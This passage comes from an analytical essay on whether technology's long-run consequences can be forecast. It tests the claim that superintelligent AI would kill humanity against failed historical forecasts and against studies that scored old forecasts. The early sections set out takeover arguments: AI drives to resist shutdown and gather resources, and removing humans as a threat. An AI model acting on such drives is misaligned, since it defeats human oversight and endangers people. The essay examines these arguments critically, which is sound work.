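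The more skilled side may also lose. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* uses AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in under a day in 2017 and then decisively beat Stockfish, to argue that superintelligence is not omnipotence. Even the best program would lose to an ordinary player if it started with only a king and three pawns against a full set of pieces. Likewise, humans would control the power stations, factories and armies at the start of a conflict with AI. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a superintelligence could acquire such things before any open conflict, but the chess case does not support that additional claim.

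Chess also has no dice and no hidden information. Many real systems are chaotic, meaning tiny differences at the start grow until detailed prediction becomes impossible. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that intelligence brings diminishing returns in such systems, because planning depends on prediction. A superintelligence might still predict averages very well, and it could correct its course as events unfolded, as the driver does when a road is closed. Chaos therefore makes its victory less certain, but doesn't show that humans would win.

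The largest gap in the chess comparison concerns goals. Stockfish's goal is known, but Yudkowsky and Soares say that the preferences of a mature AI are practically impossible to predict. The comparison therefore supports only the forecast that a superintelligence will achieve its goals, whatever they are. Yudkowsky and Soares need another argument to show that this would be fatal.

### Grounds for an endpoint forecast

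People who forecast endpoints usually appeal to what physics permits, to competition, or to goals that are useful for almost any purpose.

The argument from physics for expecting superintelligence rests on the premises that physics permits machines that predict and steer better than human brains, and that people eventually build whatever physics permits if enough of them keep trying. The conclusion is that somebody will eventually build such a machine, provided people keep trying. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this outcome easy to predict but its date hard to predict.

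The premise about physics is the stronger of the two. Human brains already show that matter can think, and it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach the limit. But people sometimes stop doing things that physics permits. Airline passengers could cross the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound from 1976 until 2003, when Concorde stopped flying because too few people would pay what it cost. The forecast also has no deadline beyond "eventually", so no event can prove it wrong, and it fails the test of foresight that Wells's forecast about suburbs passed.

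Some argue that competition will lead people to build whatever they can. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, and that no law can bind everybody. He concluded that a ban only ensures that somebody else gets the technology first, so development would continue even if every government were in deadly fear of it.

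Biological weapons are a useful test of this argument. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969 and signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972. The Soviet Union signed too, but secretly expanded its own programme. This cheating fits Vinge's argument, but it did not force the United States back into the race, because the weapons gave the Soviet Union little usable advantage. The premise about advantage seems more likely to hold for AI, which is useful for far more than weapons. It is less clear that it holds for a superintelligence that its owner cannot control, since an owner who expects to die as a result gains nothing by being first.

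Yudkowsky and Soares can't accept the competition argument in full, because they are asking for an international agreement to stop the development of more advanced AI. That proposal makes sense only if governments can prevent anyone from building superintelligent machines, and the title of their book starts with "If". Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* nevertheless describes them as believing that AI research will inevitably produce such machines.

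The argument about widely useful goals is meant to show what a superintelligence would do even if nobody knows its final goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set it out in 2008 in *The Basic AI Drives*, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012 in *The Superintelligent Will*. Omohundro's example was a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off, and a reason to acquire more computers, because they would help it play better. The same would be true of a robot built to prove theorems or make paper clips.

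The premises are that the system chooses actions for their effect on some goal, that survival and resources help with almost any goal, and that the system is capable enough to notice this. The conclusion is that such a system will tend to protect itself and gather resources, whatever its goal. Omohundro said that these tendencies would appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom cautioned that the tendencies would not make a system's behaviour easy to predict.

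Seeking resources does not by itself lead to human extinction. A company also seeks resources, but it usually stops when the next purchase costs more than it brings in, and it often finds trade cheaper than theft. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a superintelligence would have no use for people as workers, trading partners or pets, and that people could threaten it by launching nuclear weapons or building a rival. It would then have reason to remove people, and no reason to keep them unless it valued them for their own sake.

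The forecast of extinction therefore depends heavily on how likely AI training is to produce a system that values people. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is very unlikely, and they compare training to natural selection. Natural selection "trained" humans to reproduce, but people ended up using contraception and liking ice cream, which did not exist in the ancestral environment. They argue that developers who reward an AI for certain behaviour similarly get a system with other goals that happened to produce that behaviour during training.

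This is good evidence that training can produce goals nobody intended, but weaker evidence that nearly all such goals would be fatal to humans. The odds of a lottery can be calculated because the tickets can be counted and the draw is random. Nobody has counted the goals that training might produce, and training doesn't pick among them at random, since developers test their systems and retrain the ones that misbehave. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers can only run these tests on systems too weak to take over, while the result has to hold the first time for a system that is strong enough. Quirk accepts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less persuaded that it would choose to, though he would oppose building one whether the chance was 10 per cent or 90.

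*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* objects that nobody can test this case. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, has a financial interest in the dispute, but the difficulty is real, because nobody would be left to record the result if the forecast of extinction came true. The premises are easier to test than the conclusion, since researchers can observe whether AI agents resist being switched off or gather resources their tasks do not require.

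### Vinge's limit

Vinge thought forecasting would fail at the point where Yudkowsky and Soares make their most confident forecast. He predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called its arrival the Singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had noticed the problem first. When they tried to extrapolate technology carefully, they found they could not see past a certain point in the future, and that point was getting closer.

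Vinge thought prediction would fail because the change would be so large. Animals adapt mostly at the speed of natural selection, whereas humans can try out ideas in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected superhuman minds to differ from humans as much as humans differ from other animals. The mathematician I. J. Good had argued in the 1960s that such a machine could design better machines, a process he called an "intelligence explosion". Writers now use "singularity" for both that process and Vinge's limit on prediction, as *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2* notes, but someone can believe in either without the other.

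Vinge was more confident than Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligence would be built if it was possible. He thought competition made it unavoidable, while they think governments could prevent it. They disagree most sharply about what happens after the Singularity. Vinge listed human extinction as one possibility, along with a golden age in which people live for as long as they like, and did not say which was more likely. He thought the new era would be too different to fit ideas of good and evil.

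Taken literally, his limit is too strong. If every model fails, so does the model that led him to expect faster progress after the Singularity. Some constraints, such as the conservation of energy, would surely still hold. He restated the claim more cautiously in a September 1998 email discussion, preserved in a selection of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). Superhuman intelligence, he wrote, would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. Hanson complained that this seemed to mean only that big changes would come. The weaker claim leaves room for an endpoint forecast, since progress can be hard to understand and still have some predictable results.

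In the same discussion, the programmer Hal Finney questioned the common comparison of humans facing superhuman minds to insects facing humans. Butterflies understand nothing about human society, but they keep away from large animals, which works fairly well against people with nets. Finney concluded that humans might likewise predict simple things about much greater minds.

His example shows that some things can be predicted despite a large difference in intelligence, but the fate of the butterflies may not be one of them. The people who own a meadow may build a car park on it or turn it into a nature reserve. Knowing to avoid large animals doesn't help the butterflies predict which, because that depends on what the owners value. Yudkowsky and Soares need to predict the equivalent of the car park, and they think they can because almost any goal would lead a superintelligence to use the land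 for something else.

Vinge's essay contains a deeper objection to that step, although he did not present it as one. The argument about widely useful goals assumes a single agent that keeps and defends the same goal. Vinge expected superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves and to grow or shrink to fit the problem, so the idea of a lasting self might not apply to them. It is then unclear whose goal the system would be protecting. Resources would probably still be useful to such minds, but a forecaster would have less reason to expect them to pursue one purpose to the end.

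### Endpoint forecasts that failed

Even a well-reasoned easy call can be wrong by chance. Yudkowsky and Soares mention Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant who survived when her airliner broke up at about 10,000 metres in 1972. A prediction that she would die would have been well reasoned but wrong. Three famous endpoint forecasts failed less excusably, because each relied on a false premise.

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population always tends to outgrow the food supply. Unchecked, population would double every 25 years, while food production could at best rise by the same fixed amount every 25 years. In his example, a world population of one billion would grow to 512 billion after 225 years, with food for ten billion. Hunger, disease and vice would therefore keep numbers down, and most people would stay close to subsistence. He was forecasting an endpoint, because he expected this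 result whatever people invented or governments did.

Those 225 years ended in 2023, when there were about eight billion people, most of them far better fed than the poor of 1798. On Malthus's own figures there would have been food for ten billion, so his limit on food was not obviously the mistake. His premise about behaviour failed most clearly. He expected, with good evidence from the past, that people who had more to eat would have more surviving children until food ran short again. Instead, as countries grew richer, parents chose smaller families. Women had about five children each on average in the early 1960s, and now have fewer than two and a half.

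William Stanley Jevons, an English economist, made a similar argument about British coal in 1865. Coal was finite, and it cost more to mine as the pits went deeper. British consumption was growing by about 3.5 per cent a year. If that continued, it would rise from 83.6 million tons in 1861 to about 2,600 million tons in 1961. Cumulative consumption by 1970 would exceed all the coal that geologists thought Britain had within 4,000 feet of the surface. Jevons argued that consumption could not keep growing at this rate, and that rising costs, rather than exhaustion of the coal, would bring Britain's industrial growth to a halt within about a century.

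Britain used about 200 million tons of coal in 1961, when its economy was much larger than in 1865. Jevons was right that coal use could not keep growing at 3.5 per cent a year, but wrong to assume that industrial growth required it. Engineers got more work out of each ton, and oil replaced coal in ships and for much of the country's heating and transport. He had considered petroleum and dismissed it as scarcer than coal. Industrial growth did not halt as he had deduced, though he was right that Britain would lose its industrial lead to the United States, and cheap American coal may have been part of the reason.

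In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that their children would probably have electricity "too cheap to meter". Historians disagree about whether he meant nuclear fission or fusion. Both were attractive because a tiny amount of fuel would release an enormous amount of energy, which has proved correct for fission.

The forecast that nuclear power would make electricity almost free assumed, without saying so, that fuel makes up nearly all the cost of electricity. Power stations, wires and staff also cost money. If fuel accounts for 30 per cent of a household's bill, free fuel lowers the bill by 30 per cent at most, and by less if the new power station costs more to build than the old one, as nuclear stations did. Utilities already knew what they spent on equipment, so they could have detected this error without knowing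 the future, unlike the errors of Malthus and Jevons. Similarly, abundant intelligence from superintelligent machines may achieve less than expected if experiments, materials and construction still take time.

These three cases were selected in hindsight, so they cannot show how often endpoint forecasts fail, but they do show which premises to check. In each case the physical premise held up well, and the forecaster was wrong about behaviour, substitutes or costs. In the forecast of extinction, the claim that physics permits superintelligence therefore needs less scrutiny than the claims about what such a system would want and what people would do before it existed.

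Some critics use the record of failed doom forecasts more directly. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, cites Malthus, the millennium bug, and Yudkowsky's own claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity no later than 2010. That failed prediction is a reason to doubt Yudkowsky's confidence, although Shariatmadari notes that a serial doom-monger can still be right. The blog Cold Button Issues discusses a broader argument by Ryan Briggs, that predictions of the end of the world have always failed. However, nobody would be alive to observe a correct one, so the record of smaller predicted disasters, such as famines and wars, is more informative, since people survive those whether or not the forecast is right.

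### The charge of technological determinism

Ethicists who study new technologies often warn against technological determinism, especially the belief that one can predict a technology's overall effects from its internal properties alone. Such predictions ignore the institutions around a technology and the many ways people adapt it to their own purposes. Forecasts of extinction from AI seem a clear example. Yudkowsky and Soares say very little about the laws, markets or governments of the world in which someone builds a superintelligence, because they think these would not change the result.

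Their best reply is that society matters a lot before anyone builds the machine, which is why they want a treaty. Afterwards, they can say, people could not adapt the machine to their purposes because it would have its own. Vinge likewise wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. If so, a forecaster could predict its effect on people without studying how society is organised, just as he could predict a new motorway's effect on the rabbits in its path without studying how they organise themselves.

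This reply works if the difference in power is as large as that between people and rabbits. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare humanity's position to that of the Aztecs facing guns, but institutions mattered in that case. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with several hundred Spaniards. He took the Aztec capital two years later with the help of many thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other rivals of the Aztecs, after smallpox had killed much of the city's population. In southern Chile, the Mapuche adopted horses and new tactics and kept much of their land free of Spanish rule for more than two centuries. The Spanish had better weapons in both places, so a forecast based only on weapons would have been wrong about Chile.

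Superintelligence might give its side a far greater advantage than guns gave the Spanish. Whether people ever face such an advantage all at once depends partly on the path. If AI systems improve slowly, people may have time to adapt, as the Mapuche did. If several developers reach a similar level together, no system may be much stronger than the rest. Yudkowsky and Soares think all these paths lead to the same outcome unless people stop building more capable systems. To defend that as an easy call, they have to show that differences between the paths would not change the systems' goals or their power over people.

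## How accurate early forecasts were

Most of the failed forecasts described so far are famous because they failed. A fairer test is to collect many old forecasts, good and bad, and count how many came true. If people cannot foresee a technology's later consequences, forecasts of its effects should have been less accurate than forecasts of the technology itself, and long-range forecasts less accurate than short-range ones.

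### Devices and their effects

In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared predictions that Americans made in those fifty years with what happened afterwards. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology were less accurate than predictions of technological change, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

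This comparison is the most direct evidence that effects are harder to foresee than devices, but part of the gap would exist even if forecasters understood society very well, because a forecast about television's effect on family life can come true only if television arrives. Suppose that 45 per cent of the devices forecasters predict arrive, and that forecasters are right about the effects of those devices 80 per cent of the time. Only 36 per cent of their forecasts of effects would come true (0.45 × 0.8). They would look worse at predicting effects than devices, although most of their errors came from predicting devices that never arrived. At a technology's outset the device already works, so a decision-maker needs to know the 80 per cent figure, which a comparison of overall accuracy does not reveal.

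The historian Jill Lepore read *Toward the Year 2018*, a book of forecasts published in 1968, fifty years later. She concluded that most of the machines people expected had been invented, but that most of them had "consequences wildly different from those anticipated in 1968" (quoted in The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?*, 2018). This suggests that forecasters predict devices better than their effects, though it is one reader's judgement and not a count. One contributor, J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs, correctly predicted that people would send pictures and text and operate distant computers over a network almost as universal as the telephone, but admitted that he could not guess what this would do to the world.

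Wise also found that general technical knowledge was at best weakly related to accuracy, and that knowledge of the particular field was not related to it at all. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. This suggests that the experts who expected little change in Rosenberg's cases were nearly always wrong partly because the cases were selected in hindsight.

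### The telephone

Lepore counted Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, among the more prescient contributors to the 1968 book. Pool later led a study of how accurate forecasts about the telephone had been. He and his students looked for forecasts made between 1876, when Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone, and the Second World War, and compared them with what had happened since. They published a chapter on the results in 1977, and Pool's book *Forecasting the Telephone* followed in 1983.

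Popular histories of the telephone tend to focus on mistaken forecasts, and some of these stories are doubtful. A history by Elon University reports that President Rutherford Hayes asked in 1876 who would ever want to use a telephone, but Hayes did not become president until March 1877, and the White House acquired a telephone during his term. The same history quotes a scathing report in which a Western Union committee advised against buying Bell's patent, but notes that the story may be apocryphal. It also quotes William Preece, a senior engineer at the British Post Office, who said in 1878 that Britain needed telephones less than America did because it had plenty of messengers and errand boys.

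Even the telephone's inventors did not immediately see how it would be used. Early in 1877 Bell's assistant, Thomas Watson, told a newspaper that the telephone would eventually replace the telegraph. But he still pictured operators at the receiving end writing the messages down and agreed that they would probably have to learn shorthand.

By March 1878 Bell had a much better idea, which he described in a letter to investors. Cities already had networks of gas and water pipes, with mains under the streets and branches to each building, and he proposed to lay telephone cables in the same way. They would connect homes, shops and factories to a central office, where an operator could join any two of them. He believed wires would later link the central offices of different cities, so that people could talk across the country.

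Americans built roughly the system that Bell's letter described. The country had almost 49,000 telephones by 1880, and the Bell system alone had 5.8 million by 1910. The first coast-to-coast line opened in 1915. The letter counts as foresight, but Bell gave no dates, and fewer than half of American households had a telephone until the mid-1940s.

Pool thought that the best forecasters combined technical knowledge with market analysis. Bell and his partners, for example, had to find a system that would work and that customers would pay for. An engineer could judge whether a voice would carry over a hundred miles of wire without considering who would want to make the call. Pool's view may be compatible with Wise's finding that expertise hardly mattered, because Wise studied technical expertise, while Pool was describing people who also had commercial knowledge.

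Bell and his partners also had the advantage of owning the patents, which let them build the system they had predicted. A different system was possible, as a Budapest company called Telefon Hírmondó showed when it began sending news and music to subscribers over telephone lines in 1893, much as radio later did. It continued for decades. Preece's forecast may also have influenced the outcome, because his employer ran the British telegraph and had power over who could offer telephone service. By 1914 the United States had about ten telephones for every hundred people, while Britain had fewer than two. A forecast by someone who controls the outcome is partly a statement of intent, so its success is weaker evidence that an outsider could have predicted the same thing.

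The engineer J. J. Carty forecast a technology more accurately than its social effects. In 1891, before anyone had sent a message by radio, he thought that telephony without wires was possible, over distances that in theory only the curvature of the earth would limit. He also predicted that a world telephone system would require all peoples to share a common language, or at least a common understanding of languages, and would join them in one brotherhood. The world telephone system was built without a common language, and two world wars were fought during its development.

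Carty's forecast of peace was popular. The predictions that Elon University takes from Pool's book include claims that the telephone would help democracy, reduce loneliness, take business from the post office, draw people out of the cities and make them worse at writing. The American post office carried far more mail in 2000 than in 1900, so the telephone did not shrink its business, although it may have slowed its growth.

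Other forecasts are almost impossible to score. Pool found that forecasts about crime had turned out badly. Some people expected the telephone to help the police, while others expected it to help criminals, and it did both. Reported crime in the United States rose steeply in the 1960s and 1970s, when most homes already had a telephone. This counts against predictions that the telephone would reduce crime, but it doesn't show that criminals gained more from the telephone than the police did, because nobody knows how much crime there would have been without it.

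The telephone let families and firms move to the suburbs and stay in touch. But Carty argued in 1908 that it also made skyscrapers practical, because without it messengers would need so many lifts that little room would be left for offices. Pool concluded that the telephone often had opposite effects at the same time. A forecaster could identify both effects correctly and still not know whether cities would become more or less concentrated.

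Elon University and the Pew Internet project later built a similar collection of predictions made about the internet in the early 1990s. As ibiblio notes, they started earlier in the technology's life than Pool had, which makes it less likely that later events influenced which predictions they kept. Elon University found that hopes and fears about the telephone matched those about the internet almost exactly, including the expectation of world peace. In 1997 Nicholas Negroponte, the head of MIT's Media Lab, predicted that within twenty years children used to the internet would not know what nationalism was.

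One explanation for the match is that the telephone and the internet both make distant communication cheap, so people had good reasons to expect the same effects. Another is that people attach the same hopes to any new means of communication, whatever it does. The history of the post office helps to tell these explanations apart. People expected both technologies to take its business, but only the internet sharply reduced the number of letters. Those who expected the telephone to replace letters overlooked that a letter can carry a document and be read at any time, as an email can. Knowing that a technology would make communication cheap was not enough to predict its effect on the post.

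### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) is the best-known scoring of a single set of forecasts. It covers a hundred technical innovations that Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener listed in their 1967 book *The Year 2000* as very likely before the end of the century. Eight people with experience in science and industry rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. A 3 meant that it had not happened yet. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

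About 45 of Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts passed. The panel gave high marks to the pervasive use of computers in business and direct broadcasts from satellites to homes, and the lowest marks to human hibernation, cheap and effective missile defence, and nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. It also gave high marks to cheap, high-capacity communication around the world, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". Light pipes are optical fibres, the invention that complemented the laser. Rosenberg complained that a telecommunications book had left them out, but Kahn and Wiener had named them fourteen years before that book. They listed fibres as one of three possibilities, so they could forecast cheap communication without choosing the technology that would provide it.

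Albright divided the hundred forecasts into nine fields. Those about computers and communication were about 80 per cent correct, while no other field did better than about 50 per cent. He thought this was because computing and communications equipment was already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967. Lower costs let more people experiment, and the improvements they made kept the trend going.

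A trend of this kind can make a forecast reliable even when the forecaster is unsure how fast the trend will proceed. If the price of a calculation halves every two years, it falls by a factor of about 90,000 in 33 years; if it halves every three years, it falls by a factor of about 2,000. Either drop would make computers cheap enough for ordinary offices. No such trend existed for hibernation, which doctors either would or would not learn to induce.

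Albright found this explanation after he had seen the scores, so it needs support from other data. Fye and colleagues (2013) provide some in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They scored a different, larger collection of forecasts and also found that those about computers, and about autonomous or robotic machines, were more accurate than the rest. They could not explain why. Steady trends are a plausible explanation for computers but a weaker one for robots, which have improved much less regularly.

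Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that responsible people could be found to argue that each of their hundred innovations was very likely by 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90 to 95 per cent of cases. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) considers whether they really expected so many to happen. Kahn and Wiener followed the list with 25 "less likely" possibilities, on which they would have bet at odds between five to one against and five to one on (a probability of 83 per cent). If they thought the hundred were more likely than that, they expected at least 83 of them to come true, but about 45 did.

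Every item on the list is an innovation, so even the 80 per cent in computing concerns what machines would be able to do and where people would use them. Someone in 1967 could foresee that businesses would be full of computers without having any idea how that would affect employment, politics or friendship.

### Near and distant forecasts

The studies appear to disagree about whether forecasts are more accurate over shorter horizons. Fye and colleagues found that they were. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), from the same research group, found no difference between horizons, but it covered only forecasts of ten years or more. Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

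Mullins took 769 forecasts from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000, on subjects that included population, energy, the economy and technology. Analysts could check 435 of them, and about 35 per cent of those succeeded. A forecast was successful if the event came within 30 per cent of the predicted time. An event forecast ten years ahead could therefore come up to three years early or late, and one forecast thirty years ahead could come up to nine years early or late.

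This rule makes distant forecasts much easier to get right. Mullins also calculated how often a random guess would succeed, assuming an event was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. The table shows these calculations beside the results.

| Years ahead | Successful forecasts | Years that count as a success | Random guesses that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 of 47 (34%) | 7 | 12% |
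| 11–20 | 42 of 128 (33%) | 8–13 | 13–22% |
| More than 20 | 94 of 260 (36%) | 14–23 | 23–38% |

Ten-year forecasts succeeded almost three times as often as random guesses. Forecasts of more than twenty years had little or no advantage over guessing, depending on the horizon. Mullins hid this decline by comparing every horizon with the same average success rate for guessing, 21 per cent. The figures for guessing are crude, because a forecaster who predicts a country's population in thirty years is not choosing at random among 59 possible dates. Even so, the flat success rate can't support the claim that people see thirty years ahead as well as they see ten.

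The report's conclusion that every method beats a random guess is also too generous. Of the 61 forecasts based on expert opinion, 10 succeeded, or 16 per cent, which is below the average for guessing. Mullins's test did not show that the experts were worse than a guess, and the report treated this as evidence that they were better.

Its results by subject fit Wise's finding more loosely. Forecasts about technology succeeded 37 per cent of the time and those about population 41 per cent, but forecasts about the economy only 19 per cent. The economy, like the effects of a technology, depends on how millions of people respond to one another. However, more than half of the economic forecasts came from scenario exercises, a method that did badly in general, so the low rate may reflect the method rather than the subject. The study did not measure the accuracy of forecasts about effects as such,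 because it excluded any forecast in the form "because of X, Y will happen", which Mullins considered impossible to verify.

Long-range forecasts stated as probabilities are rarely available to study, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected some in 1988 and 1997. He asked specialists and generalists how likely various countries were to acquire nuclear weapons, or to see their borders change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of these forecasts could be checked in 2022. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports that specialists were more accurate than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

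*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* measures accuracy as the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a case where the event happened than to one where it did not. A coin toss would score 0.5, and a perfect forecaster 1. On nuclear weapons 25 years ahead, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. On borders five years ahead, the figure was 0.86. Nuclear weapons were therefore easier to forecast 25 years ahead than borders were five years ahead. The specialists' lead on nuclear weapons also grew as the forecasts looked further ahead.

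These impressive scores contradict the strongest form of the view that nobody can see decades ahead. But Tetlock and colleagues chose questions on which forecasters had a reasonable chance, since borders and nuclear arsenals change slowly. They concede that it was easy to see in the 1990s that Pakistan and North Korea were more likely to get the bomb than Ireland or Iceland. The scores also depend only on ranking more likely outcomes above less likely ones, so a forecaster who gave Pakistan 90 per cent and Iceland 50 per cent would do very well, even though 50 per cent is absurdly high for Iceland.

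The samples were also small, and the forecasters were in a hurry. The specialists' lead depended on a handful of events. It grew when Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the results as if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, and it disappeared when they supposed that there had been a nuclear war.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to the main question, because the spread of nuclear weapons is a later consequence of a transformative technology. But the forecasters were not working at the technology's outset. By 1988 they had more than forty years of evidence about which governments wanted the bomb, which could build it, and what had stopped the others. Someone trying in the summer of 1945 to predict the nuclear powers of 1970 had no such evidence.

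### How scoring rules change the results

The measured accuracy of forecasts depends heavily on who grades them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has published predictions about computers and society since the 1990s, claims to be right 86 per cent of the time. The businessman Peter Diamandis repeated this figure, reporting that 115 of 147 predictions were correct and 12 more were "essentially correct", meaning that they were a year or two off. The programmer Dan Luu graded the list of predictions that Diamandis had cited and found that 7 per cent were right.

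The allowance for lateness explains little of the difference, since Kurzweil's score only falls to 78 per cent without it. Most of the difference must come from what each marker accepted as the thing predicted. Under Mullins's rules, a forecast that flying cars will exist by 2010 counts as correct, because somebody had built one, but a forecast that they will be commonplace by then counts as wrong. If a forecaster leaves it unclear which he means, a friendly marker can judge the forecast by the easier meaning.

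Some of Kurzweil's predictions were wrong by any reasonable standard. He wrote in 2001 that within ten years people would be gaining more than a year of life expectancy every year. According to Luu, American life expectancy was then rising by about 0.2 years a year, and the worldwide figure was 0.3, which Kurzweil presented as almost half a year. Kurzweil was extrapolating a trend, as Albright recommended. But Albright's trends were in the cost and performance of particular devices, while Kurzweil assumed that growth would accelerate almost everywhere, even where the data showed it slowing.

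Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that none of them had a good record. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent and the business futurist Patrick Dixon 10 per cent. For comparison, he added several better forecasters from memory, including the software engineer Steve Yegge, who scored 50 per cent. He concluded that good forecasters know their subjects in depth and learn from their mistakes. This conflicts with Wise's finding that specific expertise made no difference. Wise's evidence is better, because Luu chose his good forecasters already knowing they had done well, which he admits could have biased the comparison.

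The economist Bryan Caplan, one of the people he added, scored 100 per cent, mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against rash ones. His record shows good judgement about what not to believe. But a forecaster can score well by predicting only things that are nearly certain, and that would not have helped anyone in 1900 to anticipate suburbs.

Linch (2022) notes that Luu disagrees with the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky and the research group Arb, who thought futurists' record was better. Robert Heinlein's 1949 prediction about air traffic shows how such disagreements arise. He expected a giant radar network and an electronic "brain" to control all aircraft across a continent. One scorer marked this as correct, apparently because aircraft have autopilots and the US Air Force once ran an airborne command post. It could just as well be marked wrong, since pilots and human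 controllers still direct air traffic.

Even a panel's judgment of whether a forecast came true can be disputed. Albright's judges put the use of nuclear explosives for excavation and mining among the four worst forecasts in *The Year 2000*. Yet the Soviet Union set off more than a hundred nuclear explosions for civil purposes between 1965 and 1988. It used them to dig a reservoir, put out fires at gas wells and increase the output of oil fields. The technique never became normal, but *The Year 2000* had predicted only that it would be used.

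Whether a forecast counts as accurate also depends on when it is judged. Elon University quotes the journalist Kate Field, who predicted in 1878 that two people talking by telephone hundreds of miles apart would one day see each other. When Wise published his study in 1976, AT&T had spent years failing to sell a video telephone, and a strict judge might have called the forecast wrong, though today it is obviously right. S. C. Gilfillan's forecast is easier to judge because he gave a date. He wrote in 1912 that new inventions would bring the same performance to millions of people at once, cheaply enough for every home, and he called the result "the home theatre of 1930". Television reached two-thirds of American homes in about 1955, 25 years after the date he gave. Since he was forecasting only 18 years ahead, he would have failed under Mullins's rule, although he described the technology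 very well.

Tuerkheimer and Vyse (1997) compared predictions by experts and psychics, giving partial credit when a predicted event happened after its deadline. They admitted that this was lenient. Even so, neither group did well, though the experts did better than the psychics.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) explains that he learned little from the old forecasts he examined because many were too vague to score. A 1964 report predicted that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet could satisfy this in quite different decades, depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. The same report predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 but did not specify how reliable they would be.

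Few of the old forecasters gave probabilities either. Someone whose predictions came true half the time did poorly if they were 90 per cent sure of each, but well if they were 50 per cent sure. We can also rarely tell how hard a forecast was at the time. A poll of educated people in 1967 might have produced a list much like Kahn and Wiener's, or a far worse one, but nobody took such a poll.

Checking only whether a predicted event happened can misjudge a forecast that influenced the outcome. If experts warn governments that nuclear weapons are about to spread, and the governments prevent it, the experts will appear to have been wrong. Investors who believed Bell's forecast helped pay for the network, so its accuracy partly reflects his success in selling the idea, not just his foresight.

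## Later consequences that someone did foresee

Most of the old forecasts that researchers have scored concern devices, and a score does not show how a successful forecaster reasoned. But between 1896 and 1965, a few scientists who worked on nuclear physics, penicillin, carbon dioxide and computers wrote down consequences they expected years or centuries later, along with their reasons.

### Nuclear weapons

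In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, said that anyone who claimed people could use atomic energy with the means and knowledge then available was "talking moonshine" (Atomic Archive, *The Nuclear Age Begins*). Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just left Germany for London, read a report of the speech and began looking for a way to use that energy. He realised that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two would release four, the four would release eight, and a large enough lump would explode.

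Szilard did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction. He first favoured beryllium, which doesn't work, and the answer came only in December 1938, when chemists in Berlin split uranium. He had described the kind of discovery to look for and what would follow from it, but could not make it himself. Popper's argument is compatible with forecasts of this kind.

*New report* (MIRI, 2015) summarises a case study of Szilard that Katja Grace wrote for the institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. She credits him with correctly predicting that a chain reaction would work, that a bomb based on it would have thousands of times the force of any then in use, and that such a weapon might matter a great deal in the war with Germany. He had less success acting on these predictions. He secretly patented the chain reaction in 1934, either to hide it or to interest the military, but the patent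 did neither. He later persuaded other physicists to withhold sensitive results, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France refused and published a paper that prompted several governments to start weapons programmes.

Szilard also persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt in 1939. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* says this letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb. Grace found that the letter led to a committee on uranium, but that the committee does not appear to be the reason the American work later sped up.

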